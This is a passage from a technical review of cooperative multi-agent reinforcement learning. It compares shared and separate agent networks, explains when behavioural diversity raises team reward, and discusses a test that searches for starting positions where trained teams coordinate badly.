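Another line of work gives each agent its own policy but trains the agents jointly. In early tests of MAPPO, all agents shared parameters. The heterogeneous-agent algorithms of Zhong and colleagues (2024) removed this restriction and came with proofs of correctness. Agents update their policies one after another, each accounting for the changes the others have already made. These algorithms can train agents with different abilities, but they use the whole team's information to do so.

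### When different behaviour pays

Amir, Bettini and Prorok (2025), in *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?*, ask which rewards a team can earn only if its members behave differently. In their model, each agent divides one unit of effort among several tasks. One function, T, turns the agents' efforts on a task into a score, and another, U, combines the scores into the team's reward. The heterogeneity gain is the best reward for agents that may divide their effort differently, minus the best reward for agents that must all divide it the same way. For two agents and two goals, it works out as follows:

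| T | U | What the team needs | Best with different behaviour | Best with identical behaviour | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | Minimum | One agent at each goal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Minimum | Minimum | Every agent at both goals | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Maximum | Maximum | One agent at either goal | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If each agent has to choose a single goal, identical agents earn nothing in the top row and the gain rises to 1.

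Amir and colleagues prove that the gain from different behaviour depends on the shape of these functions. Agents gain from behaving differently if T gives a higher score when fewer agents supply the effort on a task, and U increases with every task's score, unless the best identical plan already puts all effort into one task. If T gives a higher score when effort is spread evenly, there is no gain. By this reasoning, the yellow and green buttons need specialists, because a single agent can press each one, while a rendezvous requires the same behaviour from every agent.

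The theory predicted when agents with separate networks would do better in simulations of navigation, tag and football. In the navigation task, the advantage of separate networks disappeared as agents with a shared network became able to sense one another. Robots that share a network must follow the same policy when they receive the same input, but if they can observe each other's positions, each can take the nearer goal. Agents can therefore behave differently without separate networks. LOTaD uses one network that takes each agent's sub-task as input, so its agents can pool their experience and still play different roles.

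Separate policies may also help a team explore. Bettini, Kortvelesy and Prorok (2024) report in *The impact of behavioral diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* that teams with more varied behaviour were better at finding cooperative solutions when rewards were rare. That could offset some of the sample efficiency lost by not pooling, though how much will depend on the task.

### Coordination failures under both arrangements

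*Testing for Coordination Failures* trained teams both with one shared network and with separate networks. The next table gives their average rewards from random starting positions, where higher is better:

| Task | Agents | Shared network | Separate networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover all landmarks | 2 | −56.6 | −34.5 |
| Cover all landmarks | 6 | −415.0 | −396.4 |
| Collect coins | 2 | 21.4 | 93.8 |
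| Fight zombies | 2 | −446.7 | −451.0 |
| Speaker and listener | 2 | −34.8 | −48.1 |

Separate networks did better at covering landmarks and collecting coins. Surprisingly, the shared network did better with the speaker and listener, the only pair with different sets of actions. Padding evidently didn't prevent it from learning two very different roles.

These results can't show which arrangement is more sample-efficient. The shared networks trained for 100 million steps and the separate ones for 100,000, and the two used different software. The shared network also learned erratically. In the two-agent landmark task, its average reward was −76 after 10,000 steps, about −190 between 100,000 and 10 million, and −57 at the end. The separate networks improved steadily, from −100 after 2,000 steps to −34 after 64,000. A gap this large is probably due to a problem with the shared training rather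 than a general advantage of separate networks.

The study mainly aimed to find starting positions from which trained teams do badly. Agents with the same reward should predict similar returns, so if one predicts 100 and another predicts 20, at least one prediction is wrong. The test selects the starting positions where the predictions disagree most. It counts an episode as a failure if its reward is in roughly the lowest 5 per cent for that team. For the speaker and listener, 11.4 per cent of the selected episodes failed with separate networks and 10.9 per cent with a shared one. Selecting from random starting positions in this way significantly raised the failure rate in six of eight settings with separate networks and in four of the eight with a shared one. With three agents covering landmarks, it lowered the shared network's failure rate.

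A low reward can also come from one agent acting badly on its own, so these figures don't measure coordination failures alone. The test would also need changes to work with DQPRM. In the buttons task, agent 1 finishes its machine after its teammates finish theirs, so its predictions can differ from theirs even when the team coordinates perfectly.
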